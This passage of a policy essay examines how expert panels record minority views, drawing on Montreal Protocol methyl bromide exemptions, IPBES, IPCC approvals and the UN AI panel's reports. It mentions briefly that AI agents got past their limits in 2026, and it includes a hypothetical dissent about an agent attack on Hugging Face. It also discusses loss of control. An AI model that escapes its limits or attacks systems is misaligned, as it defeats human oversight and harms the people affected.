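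After 2004, developed countries could produce or import the fumigant methyl bromide only for exempted uses, including those the parties accepted as critical. Governments nominated critical uses, and the Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee, which works under TEAP, recommended how much to allow. TEAP's *Evaluations of 2006 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Matters* (2006) covers 90 nominations. The committee reached full consensus on all except four American requests for 2008, which covered tomatoes, peppers, aubergines and strawberries grown in the south-east.

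In a show of hands at a meeting in Yokohama, four of the 31 members present opposed the majority. The majority had cut the requests for methyl bromide on the assumption that growers could make 25% of the transition to alternatives in 2008, citing experience in Spain, Italy and Australia. The minority wanted the committee to accept the US government's timetable unless it had evidence specific to these crops. They pointed out that Spain and Italy were still requesting methyl bromide for some of the same crops. They also argued that growers in some other countries had switched partly because regulators restricted the supply, and not because they found the alternatives satisfactory.

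The minority statement is about 500 words long. TEAP printed it in the body of the report, just before the table of evaluations. No reply from the majority follows it, so readers have to look in the table for the majority's reasons for each cut.

TEAP's three co-chairs did add a comment above the statement, but it was about anonymity. The four dissenters had asked TEAP not to list their names. The co-chairs agreed "with reservation", disclosed that all four came from one country, and asked the parties whether to allow anonymous statements in future. The terms of reference that the parties adopted in 2012 do not mention anonymous statements. The report also lists the committee's members by country, and only the United States had four or more, so readers could narrow the dissenters down to its seven members.

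Both sides could have cited the committee's procedures, which the parties had revised in 2004 in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference*. The parties confirmed that a government must justify any exemption it requests, which supports the majority. But they also told the committee to take full account of the government's information on how long a transition would take, and to judge each case separately, which supports the minority. The dispute was therefore largely about the standard of evidence, and more field trials in Spain would not have settled it.

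Later figures allow a rough check of the majority's 25%. TEAP's *Evaluations of 2009 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Matters* (2009) shows that American requests for all uses fell from 6,415 tonnes for 2008 to 2,388 tonnes for 2011, or by about 28% a year. This makes the majority's figure look reasonable but does not prove it right, because the total includes many other crops and American companies held large stocks of older methyl bromide that growers could use instead. TEAP warned that falling requests do not necessarily show how fast farmers are adopting alternatives.

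The rule on minority views also helped the majority. If the committee had required consensus, four people could have bargained the cut down or delayed the report. Instead, the committee sent its recommendation forward without weakening it. The parties later granted the United States about 1,000 tonnes more for 2008 than the committee had advised, but the figures do not show whether the dissent influenced that decision.

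### Why there were so few dissents

In 2006 TEAP counted fewer than five earlier minority statements in almost twenty years of reports by the panel, its committees and its temporary bodies. Two of those also concerned methyl bromide. The tables of contents of the committee's February 2004 and September 2009 reports list no minority statements.

Genuine agreement probably explains much of this, because members who differed over a tonnage could settle on a figure in between. From 2004 the parties also asked to approve the committee's standard assumptions in advance, such as how much methyl bromide a field needs, which removed some disputes from individual cases. The committee could also decline to judge, as it did in its interim report for 2006, where it placed 36 nominations in the category "unable to assess".

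In 2004, however, a serious disagreement led to a protest but apparently not to a minority statement. Pia Kohler's *Balancing Expertise* (2019) opens with the parties' extraordinary meeting in Montreal that March. As delegates gathered, a committee member set up a table outside the meeting room with vegetables, melons, pistachios and dates grown without methyl bromide. She objected to the committee's recommendation to approve most of the exemptions.

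Her complaint had some basis. TEAP's *Critical Use Nominations* (2004), published a month earlier, had recommended about 12,900 of the 16,900 tonnes that governments had nominated. The experts acknowledged that they had given governments the benefit of the doubt in this first round, and regretted that this might seem unfair to the countries that had worked hardest to keep their requests small. A page of her reasoning in the report would have given delegates an argument they could weigh and, unlike the melons, keep.

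Dissent may also have been risky for members. They serve as individuals, but they need a government's support to be nominated again, and a person who dissents alone is conspicuous. The four members in 2006 dissented together and were defending their own country's requests, yet even they wanted anonymity. By 2009 the committee was settling its final recommendations by email, asking each member to "provide consensus". A member who is too busy to reply to such a message can easily be mistaken for one who agrees.

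In his 2013 book *From Precaution to Profit*, the sociologist Brian Gareau argues that the economic interests of American growers slowed the phase-out and influenced which knowledge about alternatives counted. The two episodes fit his account fairly well, since the member who wanted faster action protested in the lobby while those defending a powerful country's requests got 500 words in print. However, whatever influence growers' interests had over the meetings of governments, they did not control the committee, which in 2008 recommended about a third less methyl bromide for the United States than its government had requested.

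There are too few cases to tell how much each explanation contributed. But the 2004 protest shows that a report without dissents may come from a divided committee. With little extra work, a panel can inform its readers better by recording how many members endorsed the text, how many did not object, and how many took no part. In 2006 the dissenters noted that the other 87% had "either agreed with the majority position or did not indicate a position".

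### A dissent needs a dissenter

TEAP's rule has no effect on a view that nobody on the panel holds. If 15% of the experts in a field hold a view and organisers choose a team at random, the chance that a team of eight includes nobody who holds it is 0.85⁸, or 27%. For a panel of forty, such as the UN's AI panel, the chance is 0.85⁴⁰, or about 0.15%, but it rises to 13% if only 5% of experts hold the view.

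But appointment is not random. If the 15% of experts who hold the minority view were half as likely as other experts to be appointed, a team of eight would include none of them about half the time, and a panel of forty would include none about 3% of the time. A larger panel does not help if the people who appoint it exclude everyone who holds the view. Selection can also favour a group. The United States supplied seven of the 38 people on the methyl bromide committee's 2006 list.

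When the parties reformed that committee in 2004, they tried to balance it by region and skill. They wanted about half of the members to come from developing countries, listed eight kinds of expertise, from weed control to agricultural economics, and preferred people who had put more than one alternative to methyl bromide into practice. They set no criterion for how quickly members thought farmers could give it up. A good reason to avoid such a criterion is that a person appointed to represent a position has a motive to keep defending it. But LEAP's results suggest that an AI panel balanced by profession may still be one-sided.

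A panel can reduce this problem without quotas for opinions by letting any member sponsor a statement on behalf of outside experts, whether or not she agrees with them. Outside critics can already leave a record at IPBES, which publishes reviewers' comments and the authors' responses once the Plenary has accepted a report. TEAP's committees must answer comments from any member of the public. Few ministers will read through such correspondence, so a sponsor would help critics more by putting the best objection in the report itself.

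### Interests and opinions

IPBES defines a conflict of interest as a current interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. It calls a strongly held point of view a "bias", and wants the people who select authors to balance these biases. TEAP's rules make a similar distinction but also cover the interests of a member's partner and dependants, and interests that would appear to a reasonable person to impair objectivity, even if they don't.

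The distinction matters to dissenters because a majority could otherwise remove them by calling their views a conflict of interest. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's text, if consultation has failed, three-quarters of the other TEAP members must agree to exclude a member from a subject. Dismissing a member from the panel takes only a two-thirds vote. On a panel of twenty, excluding a member from one subject takes 15 votes and dismissal takes 14, although a dismissed member can appeal to the parties. Ordinary committee members have less protection because their co-chairs can exclude them from a subject without a vote, although they can appeal to TEAP.

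In December 2014, Axel Hochkirch and two colleagues complained in *Nature* that IPBES's pollinator assessment had employees of Bayer and Syngenta, which made neonicotinoid insecticides, among its authors. One of these employees worked on the chapter about what harms pollinators. IPBES defended its approach in the same journal in January 2015. Its Plenary adopted the conflict-of-interest policy that month, after work on the assessment had begun.

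The policy requires authors to disclose significant and relevant employment, and a committee then decides whether it creates an unresolvable conflict of interest. It does not bar company scientists outright. Supporters of including company scientists can argue that they know how companies test pesticides and may be aware of studies that academics have missed. Critics can reply that companies could submit those studies for review without having an employee as an author. The published result does not clearly support either side, because the industry scientists did not keep out the "well established" laboratory finding of harm to bees, but readers cannot tell whether they softened anything else.

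Confidentiality made the dispute harder to resolve. IPBES keeps the disclosure forms private and destroys them five years after a person's role ends. Disclosures by members of the methyl bromide committee were internal in 2006, but by 2009 TEAP was printing them in an annex to the report. Publishing a disclosure lets readers take the interest into account, although the interest remains.

An AI panel needs the same openness from all sides. An employee with shares in an AI company may lose money if governments restrict its models. A researcher whose grants come from donors worried about extinction could lose funding if that worry fades, and a consultant who audits algorithms for bias may gain from new rules. Excluding all of them would leave few people who know the subject and would remove those with access to evidence inside the companies. Under TEAP's rules, a member with a conflict can take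 part in the discussion but not in the decision. An AI panel could apply this rule to findings about a member's own employer or main funder.

### False balance and manufactured doubt

The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway showed in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) how tobacco companies, and later opponents of environmental regulation, made settled questions look open by promoting a small number of dissenting scientists. A similar campaign could quote a minority statement from a UN report and leave out the vote.

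Even an honest dissent can make a panel look more evenly divided than it is. The psychologist Derek Koehler reported experiments in 2016 in which people saw how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various statements. Some of them also read a comment from an economist on each side, and they were worse at telling near-consensus from real division, although they had seen the same counts as everyone else. So printing "four of 31 members" above a minority statement is necessary, but it will not fully correct the impression of an even split when each side has a matching text.

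A dissent left out of the report may still reach public debate, as the table of melons in Montreal showed. A campaign can quote a disappointed panel member as easily as a published dissent, and add that the panel silenced her. If the dissent is in the report, the majority can at least answer it on the same page.

Consensus texts can also mislead by leaving out a serious possibility. In 2007 the IPCC excluded future rapid changes in the flow of the polar ice sheets from its projections of sea-level rise, because it judged that scientists did not yet understand them well enough. It said so in the report, but many readers took the upper figures as a limit. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *Science* that year that the IPCC had played down such uncertainties in pursuit of consensus. Its next assessment, in 2013, included an estimate for rapid ice flow and gave higher figures. A minority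 range in the 2007 report might have warned coastal planners earlier.

The comparison with tobacco fits some AI findings much better than others. Logs and outside investigations show that agents got past their limits in 2026, and a member who denied this should get little space. There is no settled body of evidence on whether more capable agents would cause a catastrophe, so a campaign would have nothing comparable to undermine. Whether a dissent plays the risk up or down does not show who benefits from it. Companies can profit from doubt about the dangers of their products, but critics such as Bender see inflated claims about AI as part of the marketing.

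In 2015, the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed tests for harmful dissent, including whether the dissenting research breaks accepted scientific standards and whether it protects producers at the public's expense. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann have objected that such tests do not reliably separate bad dissent from good. The test of accepted standards is especially hard to apply in AI, because the two sides often disagree about what the standards should be. A panel would do better to require every dissenter to disclose interests and give evidence than to judge motives.

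### Designing a minority statement

The 2006 statement is a useful starting point because its weaknesses are easy to see. The table compares it with a format an AI panel could adopt.

| Choice | Methyl bromide committee, 2006 | Possible rule for an AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Four of 31 members | One member, with published support from outside the panel |
| Names | Withheld; one unnamed country | Printed, unless a member gives the co-chairs a good reason; interests always disclosed |
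| Length | About 500 words | At most 500 words |
| Evidence | Criticism of the majority's evidence; no alternative figure | The disputed sentence, the proposed replacement, sources, and what would change the dissenters' minds |
| Majority response | None next to the statement | At most 500 words, directly after it |
| Expiry | None stated | Lapses at the next edition unless a member renews it |

Requiring two members to support a minority statement would keep out some eccentric objections, but also many views that are merely rare. If a view is held by 5% of experts, a randomly appointed panel of forty would include fewer than two people who hold it about 40% of the time, and none 13% of the time. A panel can instead let one member write a statement but require it to cite published work by someone else, which would still keep out purely personal theories. Members who share an objection should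 write one statement together, because a report by forty people could otherwise fill up with near-duplicates.

There should also be an upper limit on the share of the panel that a minority statement can represent. A quarter would be workable, though any exact figure is arbitrary. If a third of the panel rejects a finding, a statement after the main text would understate the division. The authors should then rewrite the finding so that both positions appear in the main text, using the methods for rival explanations and framings.

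Publishing dissenters' names lets readers check their expertise and interests, but a member who contradicts her employer or government may have good reason to stay anonymous. The panel could then publish her type of employer and any financial interest, while the co-chairs keep a private record of her name. Even this description may identify some members, since only four of the UN panel's members work primarily for large US technology companies. The member should therefore see the description before she decides whether to go ahead.

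The evidence requirement would have improved the 2006 statement most. The dissenters rejected the 25% rate and referred to the US government's figures, but did not print them. A delegate reading the statement could not tell whether the two sides were five percentage points apart or twenty. An AI panel should accept sources that are not peer-reviewed, because much of the evidence about current systems comes from company reports and independent evaluations. Someone outside the majority, such as a review editor, could check that each required element is present without judging whether the argument succeeds.

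An invented example on the 2026 incidents shows how short the result can be:

Three of the 40 members, named below, reject the finding that better security would not have been enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. They would instead write that known control methods would have prevented it, and they cite two outside analyses. They would change their minds if similar attacks continued at developers that already use those methods. One of the three works for an AI company. The majority replies that stricter isolation might have stopped this attack, but that training would still produce agents that attempt others.

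Reviewing each statement at the next edition would stop old dissents from accumulating and give the panel a reason to check them. In 2009, for example, the methyl bromide committee could have compared the 25% rate with what growers of the four crops had done. The members who wrote a statement may have left the panel, so any current member should be able to renew it. If nobody does, the new edition should still record in a sentence that the dissent has lapsed and why, because a dissent can lapse when its author's term ends or when the evidence goes against it.

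## Putting a divided assessment before governments

A minority statement helps only if it reaches the officials who will act on the report, and governments may influence the text before then. The parties to the Montreal Protocol question the ozone panels' reports but do not edit them, while IPBES member states negotiate the summary for policymakers. A statement of disagreement could therefore be weakened or dropped at different points in the two procedures, and neither obliges governments to act on what they receive.

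### How the ozone panels deliver a report

The methyl bromide exemptions of 2006 show how the ozone procedure works. Fourteen parties submitted 90 requests. The committee evaluated them in April and published interim results in May. The parties discussed these results at a working-group meeting in the summer, and governments could then send more data or ask the committee to look again. TEAP reports that the committee reassessed nine requests because governments asked it to, along with 35 it had been unable to assess in the spring. American officials also met the committee during its final session in Yokohama. The final report came out in September, and the parties met in New Delhi at the end of October.

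A government that disliked a recommendation therefore had to persuade the experts to change it. Persuading them was easier because the parties had told the committee to cite studies for every cut, so governments knew which evidence to challenge.

Committee members can weaken a statement of their disagreement before it is published, and the parties can leave it out of their own decision afterwards. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVIII/13*, which contains the exemptions agreed in New Delhi, the parties noted the committee's work "with appreciation" but did not mention that four members had dissented, so a delegate who read only the decision would not have known that the committee was divided.

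The parties to the Montreal Protocol sometimes use findings they never approved. In New Delhi, the science panel told them that the ozone layer would recover later than expected. In a decision about future work, the parties then expressed concern about the delay of 10 to 15 years, according to *Montreal Protocol MOP 18* (2006) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks.

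### More methyl bromide than the experts advised

At the same meeting, the parties disagreed about whether they could overrule the methyl bromide committee. A few developed countries said its role was only advisory. Others thought the parties were in no position to question a technical body, and Switzerland called accepting the committee's figures a matter of principle. The European Community accepted significant cuts to its own members' requests and argued that following the advice would send an important signal to developing countries, which still had to phase the gas out.

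Australia, Israel, New Zealand and the United States challenged specific recommendations. The American delegate questioned the committee's 25% transition rate, as the four dissenters had. The table compares the committee's figures with what the parties agreed.

| Party and year | Committee's recommendation (tonnes) | Parties' decision (tonnes) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2008 | 4,339 | 5,356 | +23% |
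| Israel, 2007 | 933 | 967 | +4% |
| New Zealand, 2007 | 6.2 | 18.2 | +192% |
| Australia, 2008 | 39.3 | 46.7 | +19% |
| Japan, 2008 | 443.8 | 443.8 | None |
| European Community, 2007 | 689.1 | 689.1 | None |

All four governments that challenged the committee got more than it had advised. Japan and the European Community got exactly the recommended amount. The committee had cut the American request by 2,076 tonnes, and the parties restored about half of that, 1,017 tonnes.

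Politics does not explain all of the increases. Earth Negotiations Bulletin gives several justifications for them, including technical errors, new information and negotiated compromise. Of these, only compromise sets the committee's advice aside, since the committee might have raised the figure itself if it had learned of an error or received new data. The parties' decision does not record how much each reason contributed.

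The 23% also measures how much methyl bromide American users could apply, not how much companies could make. The parties limited new American production and imports to 4,595 tonnes, 6% above the committee's figure, and required the remaining 761 tonnes to come from stocks. American companies held almost 10,000 tonnes at the end of 2005. The European Community proposed capping each party's stocks at a quarter of its exemptions, but the parties settled for publishing the size of the stocks every year.

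Australia's request for rice in 2008 is a smaller case but more worrying for a panel that labels findings "inconclusive". The committee wrote that it was unable to assess the request and asked for more information. The parties still granted 7.4 of the 9.2 tonnes and made the rest conditional on the experts' advice the next year. Governments can decide even when experts decline to judge, and in this case they mostly decided in the applicant's favour.

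None of these departures altered the report. The committee's figures are still in it, so anyone can compare them with the parties' figures and ask for an explanation. If the parties had been able to edit the recommendation, the report might have given 5,356 tonnes for the United States, which would have hidden the disagreement between experts and governments.

### How governments approve an IPBES summary

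IPBES sets out the approval procedure in its guide for authors. Two to eight weeks before the Plenary, governments can send written comments on the draft summary. The authors use these to prepare for questions but do not revise the draft. At the Plenary, delegates usually go through the summary line by line in a contact group, a negotiating session chaired by members of the Bureau. The assessment's co-chairs and coordinating lead authors sit on the podium to defend the findings and advise whether proposed wording is compatible with the science. The Plenary then approves the result. Observers may attend, but the sessions are closed to the media.

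Governments do not negotiate the chapters, which are too long and technical. But after the Plenary, the authors edit the chapters to reflect the changes governments made to the summary.

The authors on the podium can resist a sentence that contradicts the chapters. They have a much weaker case against a deletion, because omitting a passage from the summary does not contradict the chapters. A government that wants to hide a disagreement can therefore argue that the summary is too long or that ministers will find the passage confusing, without disputing the disagreement itself. Softer wording is also hard to detect afterwards, because the final texts agree once the authors have brought the chapters into line with the summary. To find out what changed, a reader has to compare the approved summary with the draft that went to the Plenary.

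One documented case is the attempt to cut "biocultural diversity" from the 2016 pollinator summary, after the United States objected to a framing rather than to the evidence on pollinators.

Governments have changed confidence terms in a similar procedure at the IPCC, the climate panel. In Brussels in April 2007, the draft summary on climate impacts expressed "very high confidence" that regional climate changes were affecting many natural systems. China and Saudi Arabia objected to the term, and delegates approved a sentence with no confidence term, stating only that observations show the effect. This removed information about how sure the authors were and arguably made the sentence more emphatic.

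In Berlin in 2014, governments reviewing the IPCC's summary on cutting emissions removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The figures remained in the underlying report. Some of the report's authors, including David Victor, criticised the deletion in *Science*. Others, including Navroz Dubash, argued in the same journal that sorting countries into groups has political implications, which authors should expect governments to notice. Their point matters for AI panels, whose authors could also present a choice of framing as a finding.

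Governments can approve a text that contains contested ideas. The 2022 values assessment kept its four "life frames" after negotiations that IISD, the institute that publishes Earth Negotiations Bulletin, describes as "difficult and lengthy". In February 2026 the Plenary approved a summary on business and biodiversity that lists degrowth and post-growth among alternative economic models, according to IISD's *IPBES launches business and biodiversity assessment*. In both cases the ideas were items on a list, which commits a government to very little. Governments would find it harder to approve a sentence such as "a third of the authors think this finding is wrong", because it weakens a finding that some governments want to quote.

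### Two approved assessments that governments would not welcome

In December 2024 the IPBES Plenary approved the summaries of two assessments (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *11th Session of the IPBES Plenary and Stakeholder Day*, 2024). The nexus assessment examines how biodiversity, water, food and health affect one another. The transformative change assessment traces the loss of nature to causes such as the concentration of power and wealth. Ten months later, the scientific body of the biodiversity convention met in Panama City to advise the parties on both, but could not agree whether to "welcome" the assessments or "take note of" them.

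In UN usage, a body that welcomes a report implies that it is pleased with it, whereas "takes note of" expresses neither approval nor disapproval, as the General Assembly decided in 2001. The parties to the convention had already welcomed the start of work on both assessments in 2022.

Lim (2025), in *CBD*, an account for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports overwhelming support for the assessments, including from the African Group. Argentina, Brazil and Russia wanted only to take note of them, and India later joined the three. Their reasons differed:

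- Argentina called the assessments unbalanced and too prescriptive. It also objected that only the summary of the nexus assessment had been available when the meeting document came out.
- Brazil feared that the decision could legitimise unilateral trade measures, and thought that some recommendations reached into policy areas outside the convention.
- Russia complained that the material covered some parts of the world better than others, and wanted a more diverse set of authors.

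Argentina complained about the assessments' balance and Russia about their coverage. Both complaints concern quality, and IPBES could address them in the next assessment. Brazil was mainly worried about what other governments would do with the text. No rewording of the findings would have removed that worry, because governments may use a summary that seems harmless at IPBES to support a trade barrier once a treaty body has welcomed it.

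The chair asked a small group, which included the three original objectors, the European Union, South Africa and the United Kingdom, to find a compromise, but the group failed. On the last evening, the chair put square brackets, which the UN uses to mark text that has not been agreed, around everything still in dispute or not yet discussed. Only three of the ten paragraphs had no brackets. Earth Negotiations Bulletin also lists IPBES among the subjects that divided the meeting. Lim, who is sympathetic to the assessments, considers some of the objections valid and regrets that the argument over a verb left little time to discuss them.

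Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reports that the parties returned to IPBES assessments at preparatory talks in the summer of 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that their conference in Yerevan that October approved all the major texts, after two weeks in which the hardest arguments were about money. The two assessments were almost two years old by then. The approval does not show whether the objectors accepted "welcome" or the other parties gave it up.

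All four objecting governments are members of IPBES, whose Plenary had approved both summaries without a vote, so they may have chosen not to block text they did not support. A government may also send different officials to the two meetings, and those at the second can disown what their colleagues allowed at the first.

The same thing had already happened with climate change. In December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to welcome the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, two months after governments had approved its summary. In the end, the climate conference welcomed only the report's "timely completion".

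### How governments have received the AI assessments

The General Assembly appointed the members of the UN's AI panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The other 74 member states abstained or did not vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The panel had not written anything yet, so the objection was to who was doing the assessing, and careful wording of disagreements will not address that.

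Delegations to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, had five days to read the panel's preliminary report. They had mostly formed their priorities already, during six months of consultations that drew over 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that only governments put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI themselves) first, while most other groups put safety first.

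The United States took part in Geneva despite its vote. A White House adviser spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. The European Union stressed that governments need trustworthy scientific evidence from an independent source, and warned against a "race to the bottom". IISD (2026) reports that participants stressed science-based collaboration, and that the UN Secretary-General named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his priorities. The speakers relied more on the existence of a scientific report than on its contents. Tanner and colleagues mention no government that disputed a specific finding or cited what the panel wrote about expert disagreement.

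The panel's co-chairs had declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's work on evidence. Tanner and colleagues' forum of officials and experts met two weeks later under a rule of anonymity. Several participants thought the panel's report had moved the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building to safety and security, while others found the discussion in Geneva too abstract. Anonymous remarks at one meeting are weak evidence of influence, and the favourable view may partly reflect relief that the meeting took place at all.

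Twenty-nine nations backed the 2026 International AI Safety Report by nominating advisers, which did not commit them to its findings. These nations included the United Kingdom, China, India, France, Germany, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. The United States took part in the first edition but declined to back the second.

The Safety Report has nevertheless had some effect. Participants in the forum said that its categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law, and that a California law on reporting AI incidents draws on the report. If they are right, it has influenced law in both leading AI countries, even though no government approved it and the US government no longer supports it. Lawmakers seem to have borrowed its way of sorting risks, but this does not show that they used its account of what remains in dispute.

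### Approval or independence

Oweke describes a general dilemma in which too much government involvement damages a panel's scientific credibility, but complete isolation makes its findings irrelevant to policy. The dilemma is harder when a panel has to report disagreement, because governments have reasons to want particular disagreements included or left out.

The best argument for government approval is that it makes officials read the text and argue about it with the authors. A delegate who has spent an evening on the difference between "unresolved" and "inconclusive" will probably understand it, whereas five days with the preliminary report could not guarantee that. Governments may also catch value judgements that the authors have missed, as Dubash's argument suggests, and countries with few AI researchers can insist on including a view that nobody on the panel holds. A government that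 has agreed to a summary describing both sides of a dispute would also find it awkward to claim later that the experts had recognised only one.

But awkwardness did not stop some governments from withholding their welcome in Panama City or after the 1.5°C report. Approval may still have made officials better informed, but it did not secure their acceptance, the benefit its supporters usually emphasise.

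The strongest case for independence is that approval by consensus lets any government hold up a sentence until the others give way. Statements of disagreement are easy to trade away because few delegations depend on them. Suppose the UN panel's summary stated that three members think known security methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The country where the AI company is based might want this deleted because it suggests negligence. A country that wants strict limits on AI might too, because it makes the danger look manageable. They could agree to delete it for opposite reasons, and the authors on the podium could not object that the remaining text was false.

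Speed is another argument for independence. In its preliminary report, the panel found that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, they would double five to nine times during a three-year IPBES assessment, and governments could be approving a description of systems that nobody uses any more. But most of the three years goes into drafting and review, and the Plenary session lasts about a week. An AI panel could hold such a session without copying the rest of the timetable, so this argument is weaker than the one about vetoes.

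The argument about vetoes should be decisive for an assessment that reports disagreement, so the panel should keep control of its findings, confidence terms and minority statements. Governments could comment in writing on a draft, and the panel could publish their comments with its answers, as IPBES does with reviewers' comments. Officials would then have to read the text before publication, and objections like Brazil's would be on record early. This would delay publication by some weeks, which would be acceptable for an annual report but perhaps not for a brief on a recent incident.

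Because the panel is independent, no government at the Global Dialogue has to take a position on any of its findings. The ozone panels largely avoid this problem. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could reject the committee's figure for American tomatoes, but they had to write their own, and everyone could see the difference. The Dialogue's co-chairs could ask each government to state which of the panel's contested findings its policy relies on, and which side of the dispute it assumes is right. Many governments would not answer and some would answer vaguely, but the answers received would show whether anyone was using the panel's account of the disagreements.

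They would have to ask soon, because the General Assembly has so far mandated only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The Assembly gave the panel's members three-year terms, so unless it extends the Dialogue's mandate, the panel will deliver its later reports without a dedicated meeting of governments to discuss them.

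## Drafting an AI assessment that shows the disagreement

The UN panel's first comprehensive report is due in May 2027, so its members have only a few months to decide how that report will describe their disagreements. They can learn from the 2024 interim International AI Safety Report, the full editions of 2025 and 2026, and the panel's own preliminary report.

### Loss of control in four reports

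The oldest text, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), is in some ways the most informative. It describes researchers' differing views of loss of control and identifies two questions behind them: whether companies will build sufficiently capable agents in the medium term, and whether methods of controlling those agents will be ready in time. It also mentions a statement, signed by several hundred AI researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and notes that the statement doesn't refer to loss of control. Without that remark, a reader might count the signatures as support for the loss-of-control threat model in particular.

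According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and some see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. A minister learns from this how wide the range is, but not how many experts hold each position or why. The same chapter explains that loss of control requires AI systems that can undermine human control and that actually do so. The minister would have learned much more if the report had sorted the experts by which of these conditions they doubt.

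In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list gaps in the evidence. Researchers lack detailed threat models and estimates of how the relevant abilities will develop. They also cannot say how likely a model must be to undermine control before mandatory safeguards are justified. The list is useful to research funders because it identifies work that nobody has done.

Five months later, in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in its preliminary report that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot manage it. The panel gave no opposing view in that passage. It also left loss of control off its list of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, though it presented the list as examples. It acknowledged the division among experts only in its September brief.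 The July sentence may be true, since a risk can grow while its size remains unknown, but a delegate who read only that report would not have learned that experts disagree about the worst outcomes.

| Report | How it presents the dispute over loss of control | How it conveys confidence | Scenarios | Who answers for the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, 2024 | Differing views and two questions behind them | Ordinary words, such as "highly contentious" | Mentions broad hypothetical ones | The Chair |
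| Safety Report, 2025 | Three positions, without numbers or reasons | Ordinary words, such as "varies greatly" | Loss of control at several levels of severity | The Chair |
| Safety Report, 2026 | Gaps in the evidence | Ordinary words, such as "insufficient evidence" | AI capabilities in 2030 | The Chair |
| UN preliminary report, 2026 | No opposing view in the main passage | Ordinary words, such as "grows significantly" | Several for the economy; one path for AI progress | The panel |

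None of the four defines a scale of confidence terms or prints a dissent by a member.

The UN panel handled some other subjects better. On elections, it wrote that some experts link recent cases to AI-enabled interference and that others contest this. On economic growth, it gave forecasts that differ by a factor of ten and explained that they rest on different assumptions about adoption. It also cited a survey in which most of the disagreement was about how labour markets would absorb AI rather than how fast AI would advance. Governments need the same kind of information about loss of control.

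Its section on "possible trajectories" for AI is weaker. The panel lists what to expect in the short, medium and long term, ending with self-improving agents and exponential acceleration. These are stages on a single path, so they don't help a government that wants to prepare for slower progress.

The growth forecasts also contain an apparent error. The panel describes 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to US productivity growth by 2030 in the main text, but as the forecast for total productivity growth in the footnote. This measure of productivity grew by roughly 0.5% to 1% a year in the decades before generative AI, so AI's contribution would be much smaller than 1.2%. A rule requiring authors to explain the basis of each key number might have caught this.

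### Who answers for the text

According to the disclaimer in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, the Chair has ultimate responsibility for the report, but it does not represent the views of the Chair or any other individual. The UN panel takes collective responsibility, claims a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point.

When one person is responsible, critics know whom to ask, and someone can settle arguments over wording. But the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, has taken a public position on the danger. Sceptics may suspect that disputed sentences favour his view, and the disclaimer does not let them check. The UN panel's version spreads responsibility so widely that nobody has to defend any particular sentence. A member asked by a journalist about a doubtful finding could truthfully reply that she had never endorsed every point.

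The panel seems to have adapted its wording from an earlier UN group, the AI Advisory Body. That group's *Governing AI for Humanity* claimed a "majority consensus" and affirmed the members' "broad, but not unilateral, agreement". The panel changed "majority" to "broad" and kept "unilateral", which is probably a slip for "unanimous". "Majority" at least implied that more than half agreed, while "broad" doesn't indicate how many did.

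For each key finding, the panel could name two or three members who drafted it and will answer questions about it, ideally including one who had doubts. It could print their names next to the numbers of members who endorsed the finding, did not object, or took no part.

The panel also needs a rule for what its leaders say in public. In the United Nations (2026) press release for the preliminary report, co-chair Maria Ressa called the risks "to our species" too high. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the realities in the report were "independently verified", although the panel had reviewed existing research without testing it. Many more people read a press release than a disclaimer. A co-chair who goes further than the agreed text could say she is speaking for herself.

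### Young workers in the United States and Denmark

In a section on uneven outcomes, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI compared two findings about jobs. Employment had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel called this contrast evidence that the same technology can produce different outcomes under different institutions.

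Institutions may well matter, but a reader should have learned that the two studies measured different things. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked survey answers from about 25,000 Danish workers to official records.

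| | American study | Danish study | How this could produce the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages behind the main figure | 22 to 25 | All ages | A fall among the young can disappear in an average |
| Comparison | More exposed occupations with less exposed ones | Workers and workplaces that use chatbots with those that don't, within exposed occupations | If AI changes a whole occupation, users and non-users are affected alike |
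| Period | Into 2025 | To 2024 | The effect may have come later |

The difference in ages could explain much of the gap. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of the jobs in an exposed occupation. If their employment falls by 15% and nobody else's changes, total employment in the occupation falls by 1.2% (0.08 × 0.15). An average effect that small is close to the limit of what the Danish study could detect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of older workers in the same American occupations held steady or grew, so both results could be true in the same country.

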